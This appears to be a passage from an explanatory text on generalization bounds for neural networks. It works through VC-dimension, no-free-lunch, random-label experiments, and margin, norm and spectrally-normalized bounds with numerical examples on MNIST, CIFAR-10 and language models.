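The upper bound on the VC-dimension has explicit constants, so we can compute it for trained networks. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained six ReLU networks to distinguish the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with 55,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

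### A network with 600 hidden units

The simplest of the six networks has one hidden layer of 600 units. Each hidden unit has 784 incoming weights and an offset, and the output unit adds another 601 weights, so W = 471,601. In the bound D ≤ L + S log₂(4eR log₂(2eR)), the first layer's weights and offsets count twice, so S = 471,000 + 471,601 = 942,601. With R = 600 + 2 = 602, the logarithm is 16.2, and D is at most 15.3 million.

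Dziugaite and Roy reported 26 million for this network, because they used an earlier formula of the same order that Peter Bartlett had sent them. The refined theorem lowers all their figures by about 40%:

| Hidden layers | Weights | VC bound in Dziugaite and Roy | VC bound from the refined theorem | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,601 | 26 million | 15 million | 1.8% |
| 1 of 1,200 units | 943,201 | 56 million | 33 million | 1.8% |
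| 2 of 300 units | 326,101 | 26 million | 15 million | 1.5% |
| 2 of 600 units | 832,201 | 66 million | 38 million | 1.6% |
| 2 of 1,200 units | 2,384,401 | 187 million | 109 million | 1.5% |
| 3 of 600 units | 1,192,801 | 121 million | 70 million | 1.3% |

All six networks had training errors of 0.2% or less, so their generalization gaps were below two percentage points.

For the 600-unit network, the bound on D is 278 times the number of training images. The VC generalization bound, √(2D ln(en/D)/n) plus a small term, does not apply at this value of D, because Sauer's lemma requires n to be at least D. Substituting the numbers anyway gives the square root of a negative number. The only bound left comes from the trivial fact that 55,000 images have at most 2^55,000 labelings, which limits the gap to 1.18.

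With D = 15.3 million, the VC bound falls below 1 at about 82 million images and reaches 0.1 at about 26 billion. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) quotes a textbook version with larger constants, √((8D ln(2en/D) + 8 ln(4/δ))/n), which reaches 0.1 at about 130 billion images.

These figures depend on the constants, but the bound would still be vacuous with better ones. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) gives the best bound that depends only on the hypothesis class as C√((D + ln(1/δ))/n), for some constant C. With C = 1, the requirement falls to 1.5 billion images. For networks with no training errors, the best form is C(D + ln(1/δ))/n, and the requirement falls to about 153 million, which is still 2,800 times as many images as Dziugaite and Roy used.

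### Why a sharper upper bound cannot help

A better proof might show that the VC-dimension D of the 600-unit network is far below 15.3 million, but the bound would still be vacuous because lower bounds on D already exceed n. Dziugaite and Roy point out that a network's VC-dimension is typically at least its number of weights, so 72 hidden units are enough to make the bounds vacuous on MNIST. The connections from 784 pixels to 72 units have 56,448 weights, slightly more than the number of training images.

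The lower bound of Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues holds for a specially built architecture, but a short construction gives one for the ordinary 600-unit network. It adapts an argument that Eric Baum and David Haussler used for step units in 1989. The construction starts with 156,800 points in 784 dimensions, labeled in any way and placed so that no 785 of them lie on a common hyperplane. It divides the points labeled + into groups of 784, with any remainder forming a smaller group. Each group has a hyperplane that passes through all its points and no others.

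Let t be the signed distance of an input from one of these hyperplanes. Three ReLU units can compute σ(t + ε) − 2σ(t) + σ(t − ε), which is ε on the hyperplane and falls to 0 at a distance of ε on either side. If ε is small enough, this "tent" is zero at every point outside the group. Adding up the tents gives ε at every + point and 0 at every − point, so subtracting ε/2 gives every point the right sign. There are at most 200 groups, so 600 units are enough to shatter all 200 × 784 = 156,800 points.

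So the VC-dimension of this network lies between 156,800 and 15.3 million. Even the lower figure is almost three times the number of training images.

### No free lunch

When D is at least 2n, for any learner that returns functions from the class, there is a distribution on which its true error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though some function in the class has no error (Sutherland, 2023, lecture notes *Lower Bounds / No Free Lunch*). The 600-unit network meets this condition, since its D is at least 2n = 110,000.

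To prove it, choose 2n points that the class shatters, draw inputs uniformly from them, and label each point by a coin toss. Because the class shatters the points, it contains a function that gets all the labels right. A training set of n examples covers at most half the points. The labels of the other points are independent of everything the learner has seen, so the learner gets each of them wrong with probability 1/2. The learner's error, averaged over the coin tosses and the training sets, is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

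If the average error over all labelings is at least 1/4, then some particular labeling has an average error of at least 1/4 over training sets. On that labeling, the learner's average accuracy is at most 3/4. By Markov's inequality, its accuracy is therefore at least 7/8, meaning its error is at most 1/8, with probability at most (3/4)/(7/8) = 6/7. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the textbook version of this theorem.

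The no-free-lunch theorem applies to every learner, whatever its training method or bias toward simple functions. This makes it stronger than the observation that a class with a large VC-dimension contains functions that fit the training set and fail elsewhere, since a good learner might avoid those functions.

Sutherland also proves a version for larger training sets. For every learner, some distribution gives an error above (D − 1)/(32n) with probability at least 1/100. With D = 156,800, no theorem covering all distributions can guarantee an error of 2% with more than 99% confidence from fewer than about 245,000 examples. The real network's error was below 2% after training on 55,000 examples.

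### What the worst case leaves open

In the theorem, the bad distribution depends on the learner. No single distribution makes every learner fail, because for any fixed labeling, some learner always returns that labeling. The theorem also doesn't show that any particular learner does badly on handwritten digits. Its proof needs labels that carry no information about each other, but two images of a 7 that differ by a few pixels nearly always have the same label.

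The bad distribution also changes with n. Suppose it consists of 110,000 equally likely points with labels fixed in advance by coin tosses, and the learner memorizes the examples and guesses on everything else. With 55,000 examples, its error is about 30%. With 550,000, it has seen all but 0.7% of the points, and its error is about 0.3%. Keeping the error high would require a distribution with more points. Valle-Pérez and Louis credit Olivier Bousquet and colleagues with the general observation that the VC bound follows an envelope over many distributions. The error on any one of them can fall much faster.

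VC-dimension also doesn't measure how simple the functions in a class are. As Sutherland notes, multiplying every function in a class by the same fixed function g, with values +1 and −1, leaves the VC-dimension unchanged. If g is irregular enough, a class of straight-line rules becomes a class of rules that look like noise, but its VC-dimension is still 3. The theory gives better bounds for classes with lower VC-dimension, but choosing among those classes requires knowledge of the problem.

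Another gap in the argument is that a VC-dimension above n only means that the class shatters some set of n points, and MNIST need not be such a set. The tent construction assumes that no 785 points share a hyperplane. MNIST violates this assumption because the corner pixels are black in every image, so all 55,000 images lie on one hyperplane. The construction can also require enormous weights if a + point and a − point are close together, and ordinary training might never find them. A defender of the VC approach could hope that, on real images and with real training methods, networks can produce only a small fraction of all labelings.

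### Training on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained ordinary networks on standard image datasets after replacing the labels with random ones. Random labels have no connection with the images, so a network can reduce its training error only by memorizing them, which doesn't help it label new images.

On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images in ten classes, they used two convolutional networks (small versions of the Inception and AlexNet designs) and two fully connected networks. They trained all of them by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts the weights in small steps after looking at a small batch of examples. These are the error rates without any added regularization, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting:

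| Network | Weights | Training error, true labels | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 0% | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 0% | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| 3 hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| 1 hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 0% | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

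When Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random labels, the test error was 90%, the rate for guessing among ten classes, but the training error was nearly the same as with true labels. They did not have to change the step sizes, and training took only a small constant factor longer.

ImageNet is much harder to memorize because it has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. The full-size Inception V3 network, trained on random labels without regularization, still fit the labels of 95.2% of those images. It classified 0.11% of the test images correctly, about the rate for guessing. When trained on the true labels, also without regularization, it classified 59.8% of the test images correctly.

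Zhang et al. also trained networks on partly corrupted labels, replacing each label with a random class with probability p. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every value of p tested, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as p approached 1. So a network can learn the regularities that remain in the data while memorizing the false labels.

The networks also fitted the training set when Zhang and colleagues randomly rearranged the pixels of each image or replaced the images with noise. Training started to converge sooner on random pixels than on random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images lie further apart than real photographs of the same kind of object, which makes arbitrary labels easier to fit.

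People normally train networks with regularization, but it restricts the functions a network can fit less than one would expect. With both weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, and dropout, which switches off random units, Inception V3 still fitted 91.2% of the random ImageNet labels. On CIFAR-10, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted random labels perfectly with weight decay, although AlexNet failed to converge. Regularization does help with true labels. On ImageNet, dropout, weight decay and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) together raised the test accuracy from 59.8% to 77.8%. But even without them, the network overfitted far less than VC theory allows.

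Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on any n distinct points in d dimensions. The proof projects the points onto a line where no two coincide and puts the kink of one hidden unit just before each point. The first point then activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on, so we can set the output weights one at a time to give each point its label. For the 55,000 MNIST images, this takes 110,784 weights. But this network has one hidden unit per training image, and all its units share the same incoming weights. The theorem therefore shows that very wide networks can fit any labels on real images, while for ordinary networks the evidence comes from the experiments.

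### From random labels to Rademacher complexity

These experiments come very close to measuring the Rademacher complexity R directly. R is the best score the networks can achieve at matching random signs on the training inputs, averaged over the signs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that R is about 1, its maximum, for the networks they trained.

The labels in the two-class MNIST problem are signs, so we can measure how closely a network fits random signs. Dziugaite and Roy trained a 600-unit network on random labels for the same 55,000 images. After 120 passes through the training set, instead of the 20 used with the true labels, it had a training error of 0.7% and a test error of 50.8%. Its predictions on the training set therefore have a correlation of 1 − 2 × 0.007 = 0.986 with the random labels.

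One random labeling is enough to estimate R well. Flipping one sign changes the best possible score by at most 2/n. McDiarmid's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's, then shows that the best score on one random labeling exceeds the average by more than 0.0105 with probability at most 5%. So with 95% confidence, R is at least 0.97. If gradient descent missed a better fit, R is higher still. Adding the confidence term from the Rademacher theorem gives a bound of more than 0.98 on the gap. The network's measured gap with true labels is 1.7 percentage points, and guessing has an error of 50%.

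Nobody can try all 2^n labelings of the n training images, and the experiments tried only a few. But a class that could fit fewer than half of all labelings would be unlikely to fit every random one tried. By the exact form of Sauer's lemma, a class of VC-dimension D can produce at most as many labelings of n images as there are subsets of those images with at most D members. A class that can produce more than half of all labelings must therefore shatter a set of at least n/2 of the images. For two-class labels on CIFAR-10, that would be 25,000 photographs.

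The argument also works without Rademacher complexity. Random labels are a legitimate data distribution, so any bound computed from the architecture, the training inputs and the training method, without the labels, must hold for them too. The small Inception network has a gap of about 90 percentage points on random labels, so the bound must be at least about 0.9. It takes the same value for the true labels, where the gap is 14 points. Zhang and colleagues also use this argument against uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the trained model. Like VC-dimension, it doesn't depend on the labels.

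The argument does not apply to bounds that depend on the trained weights. A network trained on random labels may end up with different weights from one trained on the true labels, and such a bound could in principle reflect the difference.

### Language models, where examples outnumber weights

Image classifiers have many more weights than training examples. Language models usually have fewer weights than training tokens (words and word fragments), so one might expect VC bounds to work better for them. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil-first model with 2,525,757,696 weights in 28 layers, trained on 50 billion tokens, or about 20 per weight.

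The product W·L is 71 billion, which exceeds the number of tokens. Multiplying by log₂ W, which is 31.2, gives 2.2 trillion, or 44 times the number of tokens. The developers chose 20 tokens per weight because earlier research had found that this ratio makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. At that ratio, W·L·log₂ W exceeds the token count for every network with more than about a million weights, even one with a single layer. For the two to be equal, Agaram would need 875 tokens per weight.

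*Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) lists a model from the Qwen3 family with 8.2 billion weights (W), 36 layers (L) and 36 trillion training tokens. For this model, W·L·log₂ W is about 9.7 trillion, roughly a quarter of the token count. If we treat that figure as the VC-dimension and every token as an independent example, the VC bound is 1.12, which is barely vacuous.

These comparisons are rough because the formula W·L·log W does not strictly apply to language models. It gives an order of growth without its constant, and it holds for piecewise linear networks. Agaram's attention layers use softmax, which raises the same difficulty as sigmoid units, and its other layers use SwiGLU, a smooth activation function. Even for hard attention, the bound of Yang and colleagues has log(TW) in place of log W, where T is the input length. With Agaram's final context length of 8,192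 tokens, this raises the estimate to about 63 times the token count. Each of the 28 layers also consists of an attention step and a small network, so the depth in the theorem should be larger than 28.

The tokens are not independent examples either, since neighbouring words come from the same document. Agaram's developers trained it on sequences of 4,096 tokens and later 8,192, about 11 million sequences in all. If we count each sequence as one example, W is more than 200 times n. A result by Yang and colleagues supports counting this way for models that learn from complete step-by-step solutions. In the worst case, the number of solutions needed is about W·L times a logarithm that grows with the length of the solutions, so the extra tokens in longer solutions do not reduce the number needed.

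For Agaram, the caveats mostly make the VC estimate worse. But as with MNIST, none of this is evidence about how well the model predicts Tamil text, because the bound has to hold for every possible distribution of text, including those in which the next word is random.

### Assumptions about the data

A useful guarantee therefore has to assume something about the data that at least excludes random labels. Snyder and Vishwanath (2019), in *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits*, show how much such an assumption can reduce the VC-dimension. They trained networks of different sizes on points in the plane. When a straight line could separate the two classes, the trained network was almost always a linear classifier, or very nearly one, whatever its size. They estimated the VC-dimension of their nine-layer network over all weight settings at about 1 million. If training on such data only ever produces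 linear classifiers, the functions it can reach have a VC-dimension of 3.

For data that no single line can separate, they found a way to rewrite a trained network as a logical circuit, which joins linear classifiers with AND and OR and gives the same label as the network on every input. One network with about 700,000 weights became six linear classifiers joined by OR.

We can bound the VC-dimension of that kind of circuit by counting. One line can label m points in at most m² − m + 2 ways, so six lines joined by OR can label them in at most (m² − m + 2)^6 ways. This falls below 2^m at m = 75, so the VC-dimension is at most 74, more than 10,000 times smaller than the figure for the nine-layer network. With 60,000 examples, the VC bound on the gap would be about 0.15. We can choose the number of lines only after training, but dividing the failure probability δ among the possible numbers loosens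 the bound very little.

Both results are for data with two input numbers, where a person can see from a plot how simple the pattern is. On MNIST the circuits were more complicated. Snyder and Vishwanath observed in experiments that training always finds a line when a line is enough. A generalization bound that relied on this would need a proof of it, or would have to check the circuit after training, as in the second example.

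Yu and colleagues have a theorem of this type for two-layer networks whose weights all lie between −1 and 1. They assume that some network with W₀ hidden units classifies the whole distribution correctly, and that its output is always at least c on the correct side of zero. The error of any wider network that minimizes the training loss is then at most of order

W₀/(cw) + d(W₀ + c)√(log(4d))/(c√n) + √(ln(2/δ)/n),

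where w is the width of that network and d is the number of inputs. The width appears only in a denominator, so making the network larger can only improve the guarantee. How many examples are needed depends on W₀, which measures how complicated the data are, whatever the size of the trained network. Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable, because Yu and colleagues also construct distributions for which fewer than about W₀ examples lead every loss-minimizing network to generalize badly.

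The theorem removes the network's size from the bound, but it does not give useful numbers. For MNIST, d = 784, and the middle term is at least 784 × 2.84/√55,000, or about 9.5, if we take the unstated constant to be 1. The bound would be vacuous even if a single hidden unit could separate the digits perfectly. Reducing the middle term to 0.1 would take about 500 million images.

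## Margins and weight norms as measures of capacity

The constructions that give neural networks a large VC-dimension depend on extreme weights or tiny outputs. Bit extraction uses extreme weights, while the tent construction produces outputs that are only ε/2 away from zero at every point. VC-dimension allows both because it depends only on the sign of the output. A capacity measure that required weights of limited size to produce outputs well away from zero would exclude both constructions, however many weights the network had.

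Experience also suggests that the number of weights is the wrong measure of capacity. In the lecture slides *Is ERM enough?* (2023), Sutherland notes that wider hidden layers often improve generalization, although they loosen bounds based on the number of weights. Sutherland also gives the example of kernel methods, which fit a linear classifier after mapping the inputs into a space that can have infinitely many dimensions. The VC-dimension can be infinite, but the classifier can still learn if its weight vector is short.

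### Linear classifiers in any dimension

A linear classifier computes f(x) = w·x and predicts its sign. With labels y = ±1, the margin on an example is y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right. Let w have Euclidean length at most B and every input have length at most R. To avoid clashing notation, Rad(H) now denotes Rademacher complexity and s_i the random signs.

The proof replaces the error, which jumps from 1 to 0 when the margin crosses zero, with a loss that slopes. The margin loss is 1 when the margin is zero or less, 0 when it is at least γ, and falls in a straight line in between. It is never smaller than the error, and its average on the training set is at most the fraction of training examples with a margin below γ. Its slope is 1/γ. By Talagrand's contraction lemma, passing the outputs of a class through a function with Lipschitz constant 1/γ multiplies the Rademacher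 complexity by at most 1/γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class then satisfies the margin bound, as Tsilivis and Zou (2023), in *On the Generalization of Neural Networks*, state it:

true error ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin below γ) + (2/γ)·Rad(H) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

For linear classifiers, we can work out Rad(H) in a few lines. Given the signs, the score to maximize is (1/n) w·Σ s_i x_i, and the best w points in the direction of the sum. So Rad(H) is B/n times the average length of Σ s_i x_i. The average length of a vector is at most the square root of its average squared length. That squared length consists of the terms ‖x_i‖² and cross terms s_i s_j x_i·x_j, which average to zero because the signs are independent. What remains is at most nR², so

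Rad(H) ≤ BR/√n.

The sum is a random walk of n steps, which typically ends within about √n steps of its start in any number of dimensions. This is why the bound does not depend on the dimension.

With B = R = 1, γ = 0.1 and n = 60,000, the term 2BR/(γ√n) is 0.082, and the confidence term adds 0.017 at δ = 0.05. A classifier whose margin is at least 0.1 on every training example therefore has a true error below 10%, in any number of dimensions. The VC bound for the same classifier has a main term of 0.37 in 784 dimensions and is vacuous in a million dimensions. Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, derive sharp bounds of this kind for weight vectors with limited length or sum of magnitudes.

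Unlike the VC bound, the margin bound can take different values for true and random labels on the same inputs. Suppose the 60,000 inputs have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The weight vector Σ y_i x_i/√n has length 1 and classifies every example correctly, whatever the labels are, but its margin is only 1/√n ≈ 0.004. At that γ the main term is 2, so the bound is vacuous, as it has to be for random labels. If inputs with the same label point in similar directions, a weight vector of the same length can reach a much larger margin on the true labels, and the bound becomes small.

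### Bartlett's results of the 1990s

Baum and Haussler's *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* had given the standard answer to how much data a network needs, with required sample sizes that grow at least as fast as the number of weights. Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important than…*, observed that networks often perform well with considerably fewer examples than weights, and proposed the size of the weights as an explanation.

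Bartlett started from the fact that training usually minimizes squared error, which pushes outputs all the way towards the targets +1 and −1. An output with a margin below α is more than 1 − α away from its target, so if the average squared error is ε, at most a fraction ε/(1−α)² of the examples can have a margin below α. For example, an average squared error of 0.01 leaves at most 4% of the training examples with a margin below 0.5.

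Bartlett replaced VC-dimension with the fat-shattering dimension to make use of these margins. A class γ-shatters a set of points if we can choose a level r_i for each point x_i such that, for every labeling of the points as + or −, some function in the class is at least r_i + γ at every + point and at most r_i − γ at every − point. The fat-shattering dimension fat(γ) is the size of the largest set that the class γ-shatters.

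For linear classifiers with ‖w‖ ≤ B and inputs with ‖x‖ ≤ R, the fat-shattering dimension fat(γ) is at most (BR/γ)². Suppose the class γ-shatters m points with all levels at zero. For every choice of signs, some w satisfies s_i w·x_i ≥ γ at all m points, and summing these inequalities gives mγ ≤ B‖Σ s_i x_i‖. For at least one choice of signs, the sum has length at most R√m, so m ≤ (BR/γ)². The same bound holds for other levels. With B = R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the class can γ-shatter at most 100 points, even in infinitely many dimensions.

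Bartlett's theorem bounds the true error by the fraction of training examples with a margin below γ plus

√((2/n)(D ln(50en/D) log₂(1250n) + ln(4/δ))), where D = fat(γ/16).

The theorem's constants are poor. For the linear classifier above, D can be as large as 25,600 in high dimensions, and the added term is then about 11, compared with 0.08 from the Rademacher argument. But the theorem applies to any class of real-valued functions. It can also give a finite bound when the VC-dimension is infinite, as it is for two-layer networks with bounded weights and any number of hidden units.

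For two-layer sigmoid networks, let A be the largest sum of the magnitudes of the weights entering any unit. *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (Bartlett, 1998) bounds the error by an estimate computed from the training outputs plus A³√(ln d/n), where d is the input dimension and n is the number of training examples, ignoring logarithms of A and n. The number of hidden units does not appear in the bound. On MNIST, with the unstated constants set to 1, the added term is below 1 only if A is below about 4.6, so the 784 weights entering a hidden unit must have an average magnitude below about 0.006.

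Width drops out of the bound because a few hidden units can approximate the output of many. Suppose the magnitudes of the weights into the output unit add up to 10 and each hidden unit's output lies between −1 and 1. We pick hidden units at random, with probabilities proportional to the magnitudes of their outgoing weights, and count each pick as plus or minus 10 times that unit's output, depending on the sign of the weight. The expected value of the average of k picks is the network's output, and the typical error is at most 10/√k. For k = 400 that is 0.5, whether the network has a thousand hidden units or a billion. So at a scale of 0.5, the wide network can represent little more than a network with 400 hidden units can.

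Repeating this argument layer by layer makes the bound much worse. For L layers, the added term becomes (cA)^(L(L+1)/2) √(ln d/n) for some constant c, so the exponent grows from 3 for two layers to 55 for ten. Bartlett took the results as support for weight decay and early stopping, which keep weights small. In deep networks, however, the bound is useful only if the weights are extremely small.

### Why a network's margin needs a norm

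A margin is meaningful only relative to the size of the weights. If we double w in a linear classifier, every margin doubles but no prediction changes. The generalization bound doesn't change either, because the norm bound B doubles along with γ. The margin and norm matter only through the ratio γ/‖w‖, which is the distance from a training point with margin γ to the decision boundary.

In a ReLU network, multiplying all L weight matrices by a positive constant c multiplies the output by c^L, because σ(cz) = cσ(z). Doubling every weight in a three-layer network therefore makes each margin eight times as large without changing any predictions. To cancel this scaling, we have to divide the margin by a quantity that also grows as c^L, such as the product of the layers' weight norms.

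A common choice of weight norm is the Frobenius norm ‖A‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is never smaller than the spectral norm, so a network's output on an input of length R is at most R‖A_1‖_F⋯‖A_L‖_F. The ratio of this bound to the margin, R‖A_1‖_F⋯‖A_L‖_F/γ, is at least 1 for any margin γ that the network achieves.

We can also rescale a single hidden unit in a ReLU network. If we multiply its incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function, but the Frobenius norms can change. Take a network with one input, two hidden units and one output, with all four weights equal to 1. The product of the Frobenius norms is √2 × √2 = 2. After we rescale one of the hidden units, the product is √101 × √1.01 = 10.1. A bound based on this product becomes about five times larger for the same function.

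The path norm, defined by Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, avoids this problem. A path runs from an input through one unit in each layer to the output. In its simplest form, the path norm is found by multiplying the weights along each path and adding up the absolute values of the products. The example has two paths, each with a product of 1, so the path norm is 2. After rescaling, the products are 10 × 0.1 and 1 × 1, and the sum is still 2.

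The path norm is closely related to Bartlett's limit on the weights entering each unit. Starting from the first layer, we can rescale each hidden unit so that the magnitudes of its incoming weights add up to 1, and multiply its outgoing weights by the compensating factor. The magnitudes of the weights into the output unit then add up to the path norm, φ. A network with path norm φ can therefore be written with a limit of 1 at every hidden unit and φ at the output.

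Neyshabur and colleagues proved two bounds on the Rademacher complexity of ReLU networks with L layers that do not depend on the width. Up to constants, they are

- 2^(L−1) · R · ‖A_1‖_F⋯‖A_L‖_F / √n for networks with limited Frobenius norms, and
- 2^(L−1) · R_∞ · φ · √(ln d) / √n for networks with path norm at most φ, where R_∞ is the largest magnitude of any input number.

The Frobenius norm and Bartlett's per-unit limit both belong to a larger family, which takes a p-norm of the weights entering each unit and then a q-norm across the units of a layer. The resulting bound doesn't depend on width if 1/p + 1/q is at least 1, and a matching lower bound rules out width-independent bounds otherwise. The sum is exactly 1 for both the Frobenius norm (p = q = 2) and Bartlett's limit (p = 1, q = ∞).

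### Peeling off the layers

The factor 2^(L−1) comes from a proof that removes one layer at a time. Write the network as f(x) = A_L σ(g(x)), where g(x) is the vector of sums entering the last hidden layer. For any choice of signs,

Σ s_i f(x_i) = A_L Σ s_i σ(g(x_i)) ≤ ‖A_L‖_F · ‖Σ s_i σ(g(x_i))‖.

This step removes A_L at the cost of its norm. The next removes the ReLU function:

E max ‖Σ s_i σ(g(x_i))‖ ≤ 2 E max ‖Σ s_i g(x_i)‖.

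Here the maximum is over all networks in the class. Since g(x) is a weight matrix times the ReLU outputs of the layer below, the same two steps remove that layer too. After L − 1 rounds only the inputs are left, and E‖Σ s_i x_i‖ is at most R√n, as for linear classifiers.

The doubling arises because the peeling step involves a length, which is large when the signed sum is far from zero in either direction. The proof bounds the two directions separately and adds the results, which are equal on average because the random signs are symmetric. The ReLU function does not cause the doubling by itself, since its Lipschitz constant is 1 and the contraction lemma would remove it from an ordinary signed sum without increasing the bound.

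Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, note that this factor of 2 is generally unavoidable. They reduce its effect by peeling inside an exponential. For any random quantity Z and any positive λ, Jensen's inequality gives E[Z] ≤ (1/λ) ln E[exp(λZ)]. Every layer still doubles the expectation on the right, but the doublings now accumulate inside the logarithm, where 2^L becomes L ln 2. Writing M for the product of the Frobenius norms, the result is

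n·Rad(H) ≤ (L ln 2)/λ + MR√n + λM²R²n/2.

The last term accounts for the variation of ‖Σ s_i x_i‖ around its average. It is small because flipping one sign changes the length by at most 2R. Raising λ shrinks the depth term and increases the last one, and λ = √(2L ln 2)/(MR√n) balances the two:

Rad(H) ≤ MR(√(2L ln 2) + 1)/√n.

The depth factor now grows like √L:

| Layers | Factor from ordinary peeling, 2^(L−1) | Factor from Golowich and colleagues |
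|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 512 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 5.6 × 10^14 | 9.3 |

The improvement makes little difference for the shallow networks that Dziugaite and Roy trained on MNIST, but in networks with dozens of layers it removes a factor that would make the bound vacuous regardless of the weights.

The same technique works for networks with a limit on the magnitudes of the weights entering each unit, where the factor becomes 2√(L + 1 + ln d). Rescaling turns the path norm into limits of this kind, so the path-norm bound also improves to 2R_∞φ√(L + 1 + ln d)/√n.

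### What "size-independent" means

Apart from the details of the norms, the bounds for ReLU networks have the same form. The true error is at most the fraction of training examples with a margin below γ, plus a small confidence term, plus

C · R · ‖A_1‖⋯‖A_L‖ / (γ√n),

where C depends on the proof. Bartlett's bound for deep sigmoid networks has a similar structure, but with higher powers of A and 1/γ.

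Golowich and colleagues also asked whether C has to depend on depth. They consider a classifier σ(w·x) with a single ReLU unit, which can also be written as a chain of any number of one-unit layers. The class of functions stays the same if the product of the norms does, so a good bound should not grow with the length of the chain.

Their depth-free bound for ordinary networks uses the ratio of each layer's Frobenius norm to its spectral norm. This ratio is 1 only for a rank-one matrix, which passes on a single number. If the product of the ratios over all layers is bounded by a constant and the network is deep, at least one early layer must have a ratio close to 1. Replacing that layer with a rank-one matrix barely changes the output, and it turns the network into a shallow network that produces one number, followed by a function of that number with a limited Lipschitz constant. Such functions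 add little capacity.

The resulting bound replaces √(L/n) with √(ln(M/Γ))/n^(1/4), up to logarithms of n, where Γ is a lower limit on the product of the spectral norms. The new expression falls more slowly with n. For n = 60,000, even without those logarithms, it is smaller than √(L/n) only if the network has more than about 245 layers and the ratio of the two norms averages less than about 1.004 per layer. Nearly every layer's weight matrix would then have to be almost exactly rank one.

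"Size-independent" therefore describes classes of networks whose norm products stay below a fixed limit as the networks grow. Golowich and colleagues call this assumption "quite restrictive in practice", since the product is at least 2^L if every layer has a Frobenius norm of 2 or more. *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (2019) similarly points out that typical image networks such as VGG and Inception violate the assumption that weights have norm 1.

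Norms can reintroduce a dependence on width in the same way. For example, a three-layer network with 680 units per hidden layer could have a first matrix with perpendicular rows of length 1 and an identity matrix as its second. Neither matrix stretches any vector, but each has 680 rows of length 1, so its Frobenius norm is √680, or about 26, and the product of the two norms is 680. If the output weights have length 1, no margin can exceed R. Even at γ = R, the formula of Golowich and colleagues, with the factor 2 from the margin bound, gives 2 × 3.04 × 680/√60,000, or about 17. Doubling the number of units per layer raises this to about 34, although the formula has no explicit width term.

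The bound is so large because it must hold for every network with the same Frobenius norms, including those that concentrate each layer's weights in a single direction and stretch certain inputs 680-fold.

The spectral norm of an identity matrix is 1 at any width, but Golowich and colleagues prove that limits on the spectral norms alone cannot give a width-independent bound. For some inputs and some loss function, the Rademacher complexity of a class limited only in this way is at least of order R√h/(γ√n) times the product of the limits. For networks of more than one layer, their construction uses an activation function that acts on a whole layer at once, whereas ReLU acts on each unit separately. A matrix with spectral norm 1 can preserve length in h orthogonal directions, and the class can use each direction to fit different random signs. A bound based on spectral norms therefore needs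 another term for how widely the weights are spread. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) includes such a term.

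## The spectrally-normalized margin bound

The product of the spectral norms of a ReLU network's weight matrices is an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, which is the most the network can stretch the difference between two inputs. Bartlett and colleagues multiply this product by a correction factor for how widely the weights are spread, and call the result the spectral complexity. Their theorem bounds the true error using the ratio of the spectral complexity to the margin.

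### The theorem

Let S_i be the spectral norm of the weight matrix A_i, and let T_i be the sum of the lengths of its rows, where each row holds the weights entering one unit. T_i is a (2,1) norm, which means that we take the Euclidean length (the 2-norm) of each row and then add the lengths up. The spectral complexity of a ReLU network is

Q = S_1 S_2 ⋯ S_L × [(T_1/S_1)^(2/3) + … + (T_L/S_L)^(2/3)]^(3/2).

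Theorem 1.1 of the paper then holds for any data distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, every network and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

true error ≤ (average ramp loss at γ) + Õ(‖X‖ Q ln(h) / (γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)).

Here h is the largest layer dimension, including the input, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the training inputs. The Õ omits constants and other logarithmic factors. If every input has length R, then ‖X‖ = R√n and the main term becomes RQ/(γ√n), the same form as the Frobenius-norm bounds.

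The ramp loss is the sloping margin loss from the linear case. Because the theorem covers all values of γ at once, we can choose γ after training. A larger γ shrinks the main term but gives more training examples a partial loss.

For other activations, the bound is also multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of each layer's activation, and the activation must map zero to zero. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch of an image, counts as part of the activation. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 if the patches do not overlap and at most √m if each value belongs to m patches. For the overlapping patches common in image networks, m can be 5 or 9, so a single pooling layer can triple the bound.

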